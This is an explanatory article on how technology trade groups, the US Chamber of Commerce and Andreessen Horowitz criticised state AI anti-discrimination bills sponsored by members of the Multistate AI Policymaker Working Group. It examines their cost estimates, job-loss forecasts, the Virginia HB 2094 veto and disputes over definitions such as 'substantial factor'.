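# Industry and tech trade group criticism of Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group bills

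## The working group, its bills and the groups that opposed them

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group was a bipartisan forum where US state lawmakers discussed how to regulate artificial intelligence. It began meeting in 2023 and eventually included lawmakers from more than 45 states. Several members later sponsored related bills in their own states. The bills mainly aimed to prevent discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care.

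Technology trade groups, the US Chamber of Commerce and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bills, or state-by-state regulation of AI in general. They argued that compliance would cost too much, especially for startups, and that the key definitions were vague and overlapped with existing law. They also warned of a "patchwork" of differing state laws that bind the same company. Many wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state law.

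### Origins and leadership

The group began with James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut who had helped write that state's 2022 data privacy law. While working on it, he began talking with Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator with his own privacy bill. According to *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023), published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Maroney came to think that legislators stuck in "your own state silo" should trade expertise and tactics for getting bills passed. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* reports that he disclosed his plan for an AI group in May 2023 and that more than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September. In an open letter that IAPP published in December 2024, members wrote that they had worked together since 2022, which probably counts the privacy work.

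Much of the group's purpose also came from the dispute over state privacy laws. Tech companies had told legislators "loud and clear" that they disliked privacy laws that differed from state to state, Maroney told Pluribus News. In response, he wanted states to agree on common definitions early and tailor the rest themselves. The working group was therefore partly an attempt to address an objection that industry later raised against its members' bills.

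Maroney chaired the steering committee, which chose topics and set the agenda. Besides Rodriguez, it included Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican representative from Texas, and Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate from Virginia. The other members were Republicans from Alaska and Florida, Democrats from Maryland, Minnesota and New York, and an official of California's privacy agency.

In the open letter, more than 60 members said they agreed on strong privacy law, people's right to know when AI is making an important decision about them, and human oversight. They promised draft models for the 2025 sessions, but added that a model bill by some members did not imply endorsement by any other member or by the steering committee. The group's web page, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, had a similar disclaimer and stated that the group did not aim to advance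 specific policies.

Strictly speaking, then, the bills belonged to individual members rather than to the working group. Lawmakers carried them in their own states and built them on a shared design. The closest thing to a common text was a draft framework for other states to adapt, which members discussed at a hearing in January 2025 alongside the Connecticut and Texas bills. The disclaimer covered the framework too. Critics disagreed about how alike the bills were. The investor Joe Lonsdale, writing for Fox News (2025), called them "near-identical". Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, complained that they varied considerably between states.

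### The Future of Privacy Forum and its exit

The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, convened the group. It provided the administrative platform and helped the steering committee find speakers. The group alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and staff, and participants agreed not to tell outsiders who had said what. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) described itself as a "neutral convenor".

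Free-market critics disputed that description. On January 24, 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, challenged the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about the Forum's part in promoting the bills. *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*, a press excerpt that R Street republished, describes the exchange. In his February article, Lonsdale wrote that the Forum was drafting state bills modeled on President Biden's AI policy, and that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to the Forum.

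Polonetsky replied on February 25 that the grants paid for other work, that over 90% of the Future of Privacy Forum's money came from the private sector, and that the Forum had played no role in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had developed with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. He then announced that the Forum would stop supporting the working group because misperceptions about it might damage the Forum's reputation for non-partisanship.

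Lonsdale offered no evidence that grants had reached the working group. The Forum's influence is harder to judge. Maroney said the Forum had been "purely providing administrative support", according to Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025). But three Forum staff members, Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), wrote in *U.S. State AI Legislation* that it had engaged directly with state policymakers on numerous proposals. Such engagement goes beyond booking speakers, but it falls well short of showing that the Forum wrote the bills.

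Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for records of the Forum's grants and meetings in a letter dated April 7, 2025, after the Forum had left (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He also complained that it would not name members beyond the steering committee, although the signatories of the open letter had already named themselves.

Later that month Maroney said the group was "on pause" and would continue with a new convener. Its members kept working together. In May they prepared a letter opposing a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). Vermont representative Monique Priestley said in Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) that at the start of July they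 still had to settle the group's formal structure.

In September 2025 Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy opened a State AI Policy Forum, with invitation-only sessions and a steering committee of legislators. The forum did much the same job as the working group, but it is safer to treat it as a separate body than as the old group under a new host. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, announced it as an inaugural venture without mentioning the working group, and Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called it a new group. The all-Democratic Signal chat in Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) is also separate.

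### The shared design

Suppose a software company sells a résumé-screening tool to a hospital chain, which uses the tool's scores to choose whom to interview. The software company is the *developer*, a company that builds or substantially modifies an AI system. The hospital chain is the *deployer*, a business or other organization that uses an AI system to make or inform decisions about people. Choosing whom to interview is a *consequential decision*, one with a large effect on a person's access to work, credit, housing, education, insurance, health care or similar goods. A system that makes or heavily influences such a decision is a *high-risk AI system*.

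Drafters argued most over how much a system had to influence a decision for the rules to apply. Rice and colleagues set out a range of tests, from a broad one that covered any tool "facilitating" a decision to a narrow one that covered only a "controlling factor". Colorado's bill used a middle term, "substantial factor", for output that assists in a decision and is capable of altering the outcome. Even if the hospital's recruiters read every score before choosing, the tool could be a substantial factor, since a low score might keep someone from getting an interview. Under the "controlling factor" test, the hospital could argue that the rules did not apply because its recruiters controlled the decision.

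Once the rules applied, both companies had to use reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*, which is unlawful unequal treatment or impact resulting from the use of an AI system. In Colorado, a company that completed the tasks in the statute earned a rebuttable presumption that it had used such care, which an enforcer would have to overcome to win. California's stricter AB 2930 would have barred the use or sale of a tool if an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination.

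As the developer, the software company had to give the hospital information about the tool's training data and how it was made, and anything else the hospital reasonably needed to understand the scores and monitor them for bias, as Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains. The company had to share this because a hospital buying a finished product cannot see how it was trained, and the company usually does not see how the hospital uses it.

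The hospital then had to run a risk management program and complete a yearly *impact assessment*, a written review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. It could also take on a developer's duties if it substantially modified the tool. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) made an exception for a tool that keeps learning after its sale, as long as the deployer had planned for the changes in its first impact assessment and the technical documentation recorded them.

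The hospital would have to tell applicants in plain language that it was using an automated system, what the system was for, what kind of decision was involved and whom to contact at the hospital. Rice and colleagues found that when the system contributed to a rejection, bills of this type commonly also required an explanation of the decision and allowed the applicant to correct inaccurate data or appeal.

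Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the new rules, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*, so a rejected applicant could not sue under them and would have to rely on older civil rights law.

By February 2025 legislators in at least eight states had introduced bills on the Colorado model. The sponsors of the four main bills all sat on the steering committee, as Tech Policy Press' *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* pointed out:

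- Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (2024), from Rodriguez, put the duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers alike.
- Virginia's House Bill 2094 (2025), from Maldonado, set duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems.
- Texas's House Bill 1709 (2025), from Capriglione, added duties for "distributors" and a sandbox in which companies could test AI systems.
- Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 (2024, revised in 2025), from Maroney, supplied the model for Colorado's and also covered the labeling of AI-generated content.

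### The opponents

Chamber of Progress is a technology trade group whose members include Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). NetChoice is an association of internet companies, best known for suing states over their internet laws. The Consumer Technology Association represents electronics makers and other technology firms, and runs the annual CES trade show. The US Chamber of Commerce has members from every sector of business, so it represents many likely deployers of AI as well as developers.

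Andreessen Horowitz has a direct stake in the AI startups it funds. It calls startups and small technology companies "Little Tech", and its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued that they lack the resources to handle complex legal frameworks. The firm is also a partner in the American Innovators Network, with the startup accelerator Y Combinator and companies such as Scale AI. It belongs to Chamber of Progress as well, so agreement among the three organizations is weaker evidence of a broad consensus than agreement among three unrelated ones would be.

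According to CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, the US Chamber and Chamber of Progress objected to the Virginia bill itself, saying it would create obstacles and uncertainty, particularly for small businesses. The Consumer Technology Association instead urged Congress to keep the ten-year moratorium, which would have covered many kinds of state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* reproduces its appeal. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the American Innovators Network also backed a pause but promised to work with state lawmakers on model legislation in the meantime.

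Think tanks such as R Street and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, often made the same arguments as the trade associations, but their objections came from a general view of regulation rather than the interests of members. In December 2024, more than 20 free-market and advocacy groups, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Texas lawmakers to oppose Capriglione's bill as a "blue-state model".

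R Street in particular argued that the Virginia bill copied the European Union's approach to regulating technology. The claim had some basis. MLex's *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation* reports that the working group heard several presentations from EU officials and that Rodriguez cited Europe's example as a reason to act. But CSIS compared the Virginia bill with the EU's AI Act and judged the similarities superficial and the differences far larger.

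### A divided industry

Some companies wanted these laws, or a version of them. The most active was Workday, which sells human resources software and processes nearly a quarter of US job applications, according to Laufer (2024) in *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found language closely resembling Workday's own model bill in bills in six states, including Connecticut. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the working group on March 1, 2024, and Maroney confirmed that he had considered the model. The resemblance between parts of the bills and a large software vendor's draft is hard to reconcile with Lonsdale's account of the bills as leftovers of Biden's policy.

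Workday's version was also less strict than what Colorado adopted. It used the "controlling factor" test, relied on impact assessments that companies could do themselves, and gave workers no right to sue. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the test "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday answered that impact assessments were a proven tool, and that the law should treat a decision differently when an informed human stays in control of it. The company had an interest in the outcome. Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, was suing it over alleged discrimination by its hiring software, a claim Workday called meritless.

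Other large firms tried to negotiate. Google and Microsoft signaled support for the Colorado law but asked for changes, and they and Amazon gave formal feedback on the Connecticut and Texas bills, according to Pluribus News' *Opposition to AI regulation is getting louder*. An Amazon policy director said the company supported "targeted and reasonable regulation" of high-risk uses. Google and Amazon are members of Chamber of Progress, so the trade group's position doesn't reliably show what each member would have accepted.

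The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group for software and digital content companies, took a similar approach at the January 2025 hearing. In *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, Abbate (2025) called the draft framework "thoughtful" on the association's behalf but asked for substantial amendments, including narrower definitions of "algorithmic discrimination" and "substantial factor". She also asked that the Connecticut bill limit the attorney general's power to demand data and drop its section on labeling AI-generated content.

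Consumer advocates saw less difference between negotiating over the bills and opposing them. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025) reported that most of the witnesses invited to that hearing came from industry and "offered ways to weaken the policies". Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues similarly reported in *First major attempts to regulate AI face headwinds from all sides*, for the Associated Press, that companies tentatively supported the bills but resisted the measures that would hold them accountable.

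## Compliance costs and harm to startups

Critics of the member bills' cost argued that impact assessments, records and notices take about as much work at a small firm as at a large one, so they consume a larger share of the small firm's revenue. Large companies can absorb the expense, these critics said, and the law ends up protecting them from new competitors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association was still making the cost argument in January 2026, when it testified against a similar bill in Washington State (CCIA, 2026).

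California hired economists to estimate what its new privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions would cost. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes their method. The economists allowed 120 hours for a first risk assessment, or $6,768 at average wages, and $21,874 to $32,810 of programmers' time for the rules on automated decisions. The total is roughly $29,000 to $40,000 per business in the first year, which would be 3% to 4% of revenue at a company with $1 million in sales and almost nothing at a company with $1 billion.

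A small firm might pay more than a large one for the same task. The economists assumed that a company's own staff would do the work, but Rinehart pointed out that many small businesses would have to hire consultants. At $148 an hour, the risk assessment alone would cost $17,760. Rinehart also called estimates of this kind "notoriously unreliable." When he asked three chatbots to estimate the hours for the assessment, their answers varied widely. Two gave 400 to 580 hours and the third gave 90 to 250.

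The argument is weakest in assuming that costs stay flat as a company grows, since a large company usually has more systems to assess. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposed Virginia's House Bill 2094, warned of yearly costs between $10,000 and $500,000 for small businesses and over $10 million for large corporations. On those numbers, a large company would pay at least 20 times as much as a small one. Its costs could still be a smaller share of its revenue, but the institute's figures don't show whether they would be.

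### Startups and small employers

Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz spoke up for startups before state officials at a Council of State Governments conference in New Orleans in December 2024. According to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers are warned that AI regulation could stifle innovation*, he said the risk assessments in Colorado's law made it much harder for AI startups to "enter the market and compete with larger platforms". He wanted lawmakers to weigh costs against benefits, find out how existing laws applied to AI, and then fill any gaps. In October 2024, a Colorado chief executive told a state task force that smaller companies were "existentially scared for their lives".

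Vermont Representative Monique Priestley heard Perault speak and was unpersuaded. Priestley said that industry always wanted lawmakers to wait for demonstrated harms, and that lawmakers had already made that mistake with social media and data privacy. That argument responds to calls for delay but doesn't address the claim that assessments favor large companies.

Andreessen Horowitz made a similar case against laws that require AI companies to disclose information such as their training data. It told Axios that mandated disclosures would be "extraordinarily expensive" for startups, which could face penalties for wrong information, and that the mandates might violate the First Amendment. The firm proposed a shorter fact sheet, "AI Model Facts", for developers of base models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It would list details such as the model's release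 date, its terms of service and the date its training stopped. A startup could fill it in cheaply, but it would do little to help a hospital find out whether a résumé-screening tool is biased.

The US Chamber of Commerce (2025) worried more about ordinary businesses that use AI. In a letter asking Virginia's governor to veto HB 2094, it complained that the bill had "no explicit small business relief", unlike the state's data privacy law. It added that 98% of small businesses used tools that were "in some way AI-enabled". That percentage is a poor guide to how many would have had to comply, because the bill covered only high-risk systems and would have placed no duties on a shop for using an AI spam filter.

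Small employers that use AI to hire or lend had a stronger complaint. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association objected that companies would have to repeat assessments every year no matter how little a system had changed, according to its *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill*.

Other small companies disagreed. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), which summarizes testimony on the bill, records support from VRSim, a small Connecticut firm. Its chief executive, Matthew Wallace, said that extra costs stayed low because the bill required testing only for bias. VRSim also stood to benefit from the bill, since it wanted the proposed AI institute to support small businesses.

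### How Chamber of Progress reached $290 million

Chamber of Progress estimated that HB 2094 would cost Virginia's AI companies $290 million, and that Connecticut's 2025 bill would cost about $224 million. The steps are clearest in Chamber of Progress' *Please oppose SB 936 and protect AI innovation in Maryland* (2025), its testimony on a similar bill:

1. Take the value of the US AI market, $66.2 billion in 2025.
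2. Multiply it by Maryland's share of US searches for AI, 2.50%. This gives a Maryland AI market of $1.66 billion.
3. Multiply that by 17.22%, which comes from a study for the European Commission of what it would cost to comply with the EU's AI Act, as a share of the cost of building a model. The result is $285 million.
4. Add another $285 million whenever companies have updated all their models.

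Virginia's figure fits the same formula. The group valued the state's AI sector at $1.71 billion, and 17.22% of that is about $294 million. If it used the same percentage for Connecticut, it must have valued that state's AI market at about $1.3 billion.

The $290 million figure is right only if a state's share of searches matches its share of the AI business. The value of the AI market would also have to equal the cost of building AI systems, because the 17% is a share of building costs. Virginia's bill would have to be as expensive to follow as the EU's AI Act, although CSIS found far more differences than similarities between the two.

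Most importantly, Chamber of Progress's estimate holds only if nearly every AI system in Virginia is high-risk. If high-risk systems made up a fifth of the $1.71 billion, the same formula would give about $59 million. The claim about updates is also doubtful, because California's economists expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first, while Chamber of Progress counted the full first-year cost again.

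The formula may also omit some costs, such as what a hospital would spend assessing a tool it bought, because it uses a percentage of what developers spend building one. Even so, $290 million is closer to the cost of applying EU rules to all AI in Virginia than to that of HB 2094.

Europeans had already had this argument over the EU's AI Act. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the European Commission's impact assessment to predict that the act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. According to Tech Monitor, the Commission replied that the think tank had overestimated how many systems faced the strict duties, which applied only to high-risk uses. Ben Mueller, who wrote the study, agreed that this was the issue, saying in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate rested on "what fraction of AI systems will be deemed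 high risk".

Mueller and the Commission also disagreed about whether to count the cost of a quality management system, which can take hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. The Commission left it out because most companies making AI systems already had one. Startups may be less likely to have one. Helzer, writing for the US Chamber, cites EU figures of €300,000 to €400,000 in initial costs for a small firm that develops high-risk AI, plus €29,277 a year for each system. Costs that high would support the argument about startups, but they are estimates for the EU's law, not the member bills.

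### Forecasts of lost jobs

Other critics forecast job losses. Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) wrote *Unintended Costs* for the Common Sense Institute, a research group that promotes free enterprise. They used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to study Colorado's 2024 law, and assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors: finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. REMI projected that these higher costs would reduce output and employment, with a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030, including over 13,300 in health care and over 11,000 in real estate.

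The job losses therefore follow from the 1% figure, which is an assumption and not a measurement of compliance costs. The report says 1% was chosen to be conservative, because data were scarce, and to show that even a minimal burden could do serious damage, but whether 1% is minimal is in dispute. The report counts 259,360 health care workers in Colorado with an average wage of $76,417, so 1% of their wages alone is about $198 million a year. Elsewhere it puts the cost of following the law's rules on hiring and other personnel decisions at $49.7 million to $99.4 million for all of the state's employers together. That range is also an assumption and covers different duties, but it makes the report's description of the 1% as "highly conservative" hard to accept.

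To estimate the effect on developers, Young and colleagues used research on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The economists Jia, Jin and Wagman had found that venture capital deals in the EU fell by at least 17% after the law took effect, and that the average deal raised about 40% less. Young and colleagues applied these figures to the expected growth of venture capital in Colorado. They projected about $50 million less investment in 2026 and 328 fewer jobs in 2030 using the 17% figure, and 764 fewer jobs using the 40% figure.

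The report then applied a 40% cut to the growth of Colorado's whole technology sector to get 30,359 jobs, one of its key findings. It gave little reason to think that a drop in the size of funding deals would cause an equal drop in the growth of an industry that makes up a fifth of the state's economy. Without that step, the estimate stays below a thousand jobs.

The US Chamber extended the analysis to the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) used REMI and the institute's method to estimate that rules like Colorado's could slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17% and eliminate 92,000 jobs. They did not show how they derived the 0.17%. They also wrote that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" in Colorado, which on a national scale could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

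The institute had not projected this. Young and colleagues took the 1% from a study of Florida by the James Madison Institute, another think tank, and acknowledged that the study simply assumed it. The US Chamber's figure of 713,000 jobs is therefore based on an assumption about a different state.

A survey of small businesses gave Crenshaw and Richards more direct evidence. About a third of owners said they would use AI less if they had to comply with rules like those in Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. These answers show that many owners were worried, but they don't measure what compliance would cost. The same article put the cost of California's new rules at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business, but that figure covers privacy and cybersecurity requirements, not just the rules on automated decisions.

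The forecasts can no longer be checked against events in Colorado, because the state repealed and replaced its 2024 law on May 14, 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect (*Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

### Exemptions, safe harbors and chances to cure

Colorado's 2024 law excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk management program and the impact assessment, on conditions that included not training the system on their own data. The exemption helped a small clinic that bought a screening tool, but not the startup that built it. Pluribus News mentions that lawmakers also tried to exempt smaller developers, but Governor Jared Polis still worried about the effect on innovation, and Perault still objected to the assessments.

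In Connecticut, the Business and Industry Association and a local chamber of commerce asked for a small-business exemption in 2025. So did Rock Vitale, the founder of a small company, who otherwise supported the bill. Instead of an exemption, the bill provided for a small-business assistance program run by the attorney general's office and a state regulatory sandbox. An exemption would have saved small businesses more money, but a job applicant can lose just as much when a small employer's software discriminates as when a large employer's does.

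HB 2094 had no small-business exemption, but it had safe harbors, which protect companies that follow set steps. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the bill presumed that a risk management program complied if it relied on a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A single impact assessment could cover several comparable systems. The bill's supporters noted in the Transparency Coalition's *Victory in Virginia* that companies could also reuse an assessment completed under an equivalent law. These provisions would have cut duplicate paperwork mostly for companies with several systems or business in several states, and a startup with one product would still have had to write its first assessment.

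Consumer groups thought the safe harbors were too generous. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) wrote to Virginia officials asking them to remove the presumptions, which it said let companies "avoid liability for using AI systems to discriminate".

The bill also gave companies a chance to fix, or "cure," a violation before the state penalized them. The Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025) reports that violators would have had 45 days. Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* describes this right as discretionary, so a small firm couldn't necessarily count on it. Chamber of Progress opposed Maryland's bill but praised a similar provision in it, while saying startups might need more time than large companies. Consumer Reports wanted Connecticut to drop its cure provision.

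Critics' cost argument was mostly about paperwork, whereas a cure period reduces the risk of a fine. Colorado's 2026 replacement law came closer to what they wanted. It added a 60-day cure period and removed the requirements for risk management programs and extensive assessments, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Regulatory Roundup*.

### The veto of Virginia's HB 2094

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 on February 20, 2025. Its sponsor, Michelle Lopes Maldonado, wrote a narrower bill than Colorado's, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia’s High-Risk AI Developer and Deployer Act Awaits Governor’s Signature* (2025). It still passed along party lines and, according to Baker McKenzie's *Governor Youngkin Nixes Virginia AI Bill* (2025), only by slim margins.

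Opponents then turned to Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican. The US Chamber had sent its veto letter the day before final passage, arguing that legislators had not studied the effect on small businesses or checked whether existing Virginia law already covered the same harms. NetChoice also asked for a veto, saying the bill followed a restrictive European model that had hurt innovation and growth. R Street Institute's *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* had already told legislators that probably only the largest technology companies could afford to comply.

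Adam Kovacevich, the chief executive of Chamber of Progress, made this argument in an op-ed for Cardinal News, a Virginia news site. He cited the $290 million estimate and wrote that Nvidia or Google "might not bat an eye" at the expense, while startups "could be devastated". He warned that the bill could turn Virginia from an AI hub into a "ghost town". Google is a member of Chamber of Progress, so by this reasoning the group was opposing a bill that would have given one of its own members an advantage. The argument could still be right, since a large company may prefer to avoid a cost even if it would hurt smaller rivals more.

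Governor Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24. IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* notes that he could have returned it to the legislature with amendments instead. In his *Governor's Veto* (2025), he wrote that the bill put an "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups that lack large legal compliance departments". He also agreed with critics that existing laws protected consumers, and said the bill would harm new jobs and investment. He did not mention the European Union or differing state laws.

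Some accounts of the veto put the bill's cost to AI developers at "nearly $30 million". The veto message contains no dollar figure. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2025) credits the number to unnamed "industry analysts". Michelle Dunkin of Jackson Lewis, another law firm, gives it without a source right after describing the governor's concerns. The privacy blogger Dissent (2025) reposted that passage in *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill*. The figure is about a tenth of the Chamber of Progress estimate, which CIO Dive correctly reported as $290 million. Neither law firm explains the difference, and the origin of the smaller number is unclear.

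Renee Ding, a supporter of the bill who manages a fund for Democratic candidates, criticized the larger cost estimate in Cardinal News (2025), writing that the industry's figures were inflated to the point that they "border on fraud". She argued that the bill was narrow and that its drafters had consulted industry thoroughly, but she offered no estimate of her own.

Maldonado relied less on the numbers. She described the bill as balancing business and consumer views that were "often diametrically opposed", according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). She had been willing to keep improving the bill before it took effect in 2026 if Youngkin signed it. She also said she was prepared to reintroduce it the following year. Like Priestley, she cited social media as a case where lawmakers had waited too long.

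Consumer groups criticized the vetoed bill as too weak. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) called it "almost meaningless in practice" because of its loopholes and exemptions. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said that lawmakers who wanted to protect their constituents should be "setting their sights higher". Maldonado's concessions on cost had weakened consumer advocates' support for the bill without winning over the trade groups.

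## Vague definitions and overlap with existing law

Critics argued that companies couldn't tell how many of their AI systems the member bills covered, and the cost of the bills depended on that number. One of the most detailed objections came from the State Privacy and Security Coalition, an industry group that opposed Connecticut's 2025 bill. Its counsel, William Martinez, went through the bill term by term and proposed new wording, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's committee report. Consumer groups also found several terms unclear, but worried that companies would use the uncertainty to escape the law.

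### Which decisions and systems counted

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defined a *consequential decision* as one with a "legal, material or similarly significant effect" on a consumer. Rejecting a job applicant clearly qualifies, but the definition also mentioned plagiarism detection and short-term lodging. If software flags a student's essay and the teacher only gives a warning, it is unclear whether the effect is significant enough. Martinez asked for a clearer definition, and Yale New Haven Health System complained that the bill reached "practically every use of AI in healthcare".

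Whether a system was *high-risk* depended on how people used it, so a general chatbot could become high-risk once a manager asked it to rank job applicants. The bill exempted spreadsheets, spell checkers and other everyday tools, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Martinez rightly called the language "circular". The exemption had no effect, because a spreadsheet that was not a substantial factor was not high-risk in the first place.

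Martinez wanted to limit the high-risk label to systems whose decisions no human reviews. Legislators didn't go that far, but after the hearing they rewrote the definition to cover a system that "is intended" to make or heavily influence such decisions (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025, substitute text). The change would protect a developer whose customer used a product in an unexpected way, but it could also start arguments about what the developer intended.

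### "Substantial factor" and human review

Suppose that software ranks 300 résumés and a recruiter reads the top 20. The ranking would count as a *substantial factor* under Colorado's 2024 law because it could alter the outcome. Connecticut's 2024 bill used the same test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2024). In 2025, however, Connecticut's drafters required that the output actually "alters the outcome". Applying that test requires working out whom the recruiter would have chosen without the ranking. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that even a person closely involved in the decision might struggle to do this, and that the attorney general would find it harder still.

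Two other clauses made the résumé case harder to settle. One covered any recommendation used "as a basis" for a consequential decision, which seems to include the ranking. The other excluded output if a person took part in the data processing behind it, meaningfully considered the data and had authority to change the result. The recruiter considered the résumés, but only after the software had ranked them, so it is unclear whether the exclusion would apply.

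Industry groups wanted the bills to give more weight to human review. AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, asked to exempt decisions under human oversight, arguing that a decision by AI alone carries a different level of risk from a human decision that AI assists. Workday supported the bill's general framework but said that the term "substantial factor" would unintentionally cover some low-risk tools.

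Consumer groups wanted the opposite change. EPIC (2025) warned that employers could avoid the law by having someone "rubber-stamp" the software's recommendations. Scherer (2024), testifying for the Center for Democracy and Technology, proposed covering any system that "makes, or assists in making" a consequential decision. Consumer Reports cited research showing that people tend to defer to automated systems even when they suspect a malfunction. That weakens the case for a broad exemption, because a recruiter who can overrule a ranking may rarely do it.

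EPIC and Consumer Reports also criticized an exemption for any "narrow procedural task", a phrase the bill didn't define. An employer might claim that screening résumés was such a task, even though the bill listed hiring among the decisions it covered. EPIC said the drafters had apparently taken the exemption from the EU's AI Act, without the strong privacy law that accompanies it in Europe.

Evidence from New York City suggests that vague definitions can reduce what companies do to comply, whereas trade groups mostly warned that vagueness would add to companies' burden. The city requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of hiring software that will "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked 391 employers. Fewer than 20 had posted the required audits or notices, according to EPIC, and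 the researchers thought this was partly because employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. Some of the 391 may not have used covered software, so the count is not a rate of violations.

### "Algorithmic discrimination" and "reasonable care"

Connecticut's bill defined *algorithmic discrimination* as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", whether or not anyone intended it. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to discrimination law that employers already had to follow. For example, if a hiring tool marks down gaps in employment and so rejects more women than men, the legality of this depends partly on whether the employer can justify the practice as necessary for the job. Courts usually decide such questions after someone complains, but under the bill, companies would have had to anticipate the answers, and a software vendor would have had to do so for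 many different customers.

The duty of reasonable care could also be hard to apply. An employer might test its software, discover that it rejects older applicants more often, and find no better product on the market. The term doesn't specify whether the employer must then stop using the software, adjust it, or just watch the results more closely.

Workday supported the rebuttable presumption, which gave some certainty to companies that completed the required steps. Consumer Reports opposed it because a company could benefit even if its software had discriminated. The ACLU of Connecticut complained that companies had to complete an impact assessment but did not have to fix any discrimination they found.

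Consumer Reports also pointed out that a company could comply with the new law and still break employment law with the same tool, which might confuse juries. Both Consumer Reports and EPIC preferred to ban discriminatory uses outright. A ban would end disputes over how much care is enough, but a company could then break the law through a bias it could not reasonably have foreseen.

### Developers and deployers

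A *deployer* that modified a tool could also become a *developer*. In Connecticut, the test was whether a deliberate change "materially increases the risk of algorithmic discrimination". If a hospital retrained a hiring tool on records of its past hires, it might not know whether the developer duties also applied until it had tested the new version.

The 2025 bill added a third role, the "integrator", for a company that builds someone else's high-risk system into its own product without substantially modifying it. Martinez wanted to delete the term to avoid confusion. He also asked for clearer definitions of "developer", "deployer" and "deploy", and wanted the rule on modifications to apply only to high-risk systems.

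Part of this dispute was about how to divide duties between developers and deployers, which clearer definitions would not have settled. Workday objected to a requirement that developers disclose the results of customers' ongoing tests, because developers often can't see customers' data after a sale. It wanted the bill to state that deployers remained responsible for their own legal obligations. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, later argued for moving impact assessments from deployers to developers.

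### Existing law, untraceable bias and trade secrets

Chamber of Progress (2024) raised a broader objection in testimony against Colorado's bill in April 2024. The group argued that it was "not always possible" to pinpoint the source of a discriminatory outcome or decide who was responsible. Bias might come from the training data, the person who approved the software's output, or something else. The testimony cited an article by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, but the quoted passage only says that biases can arise inside AI systems and grow as the algorithms change.

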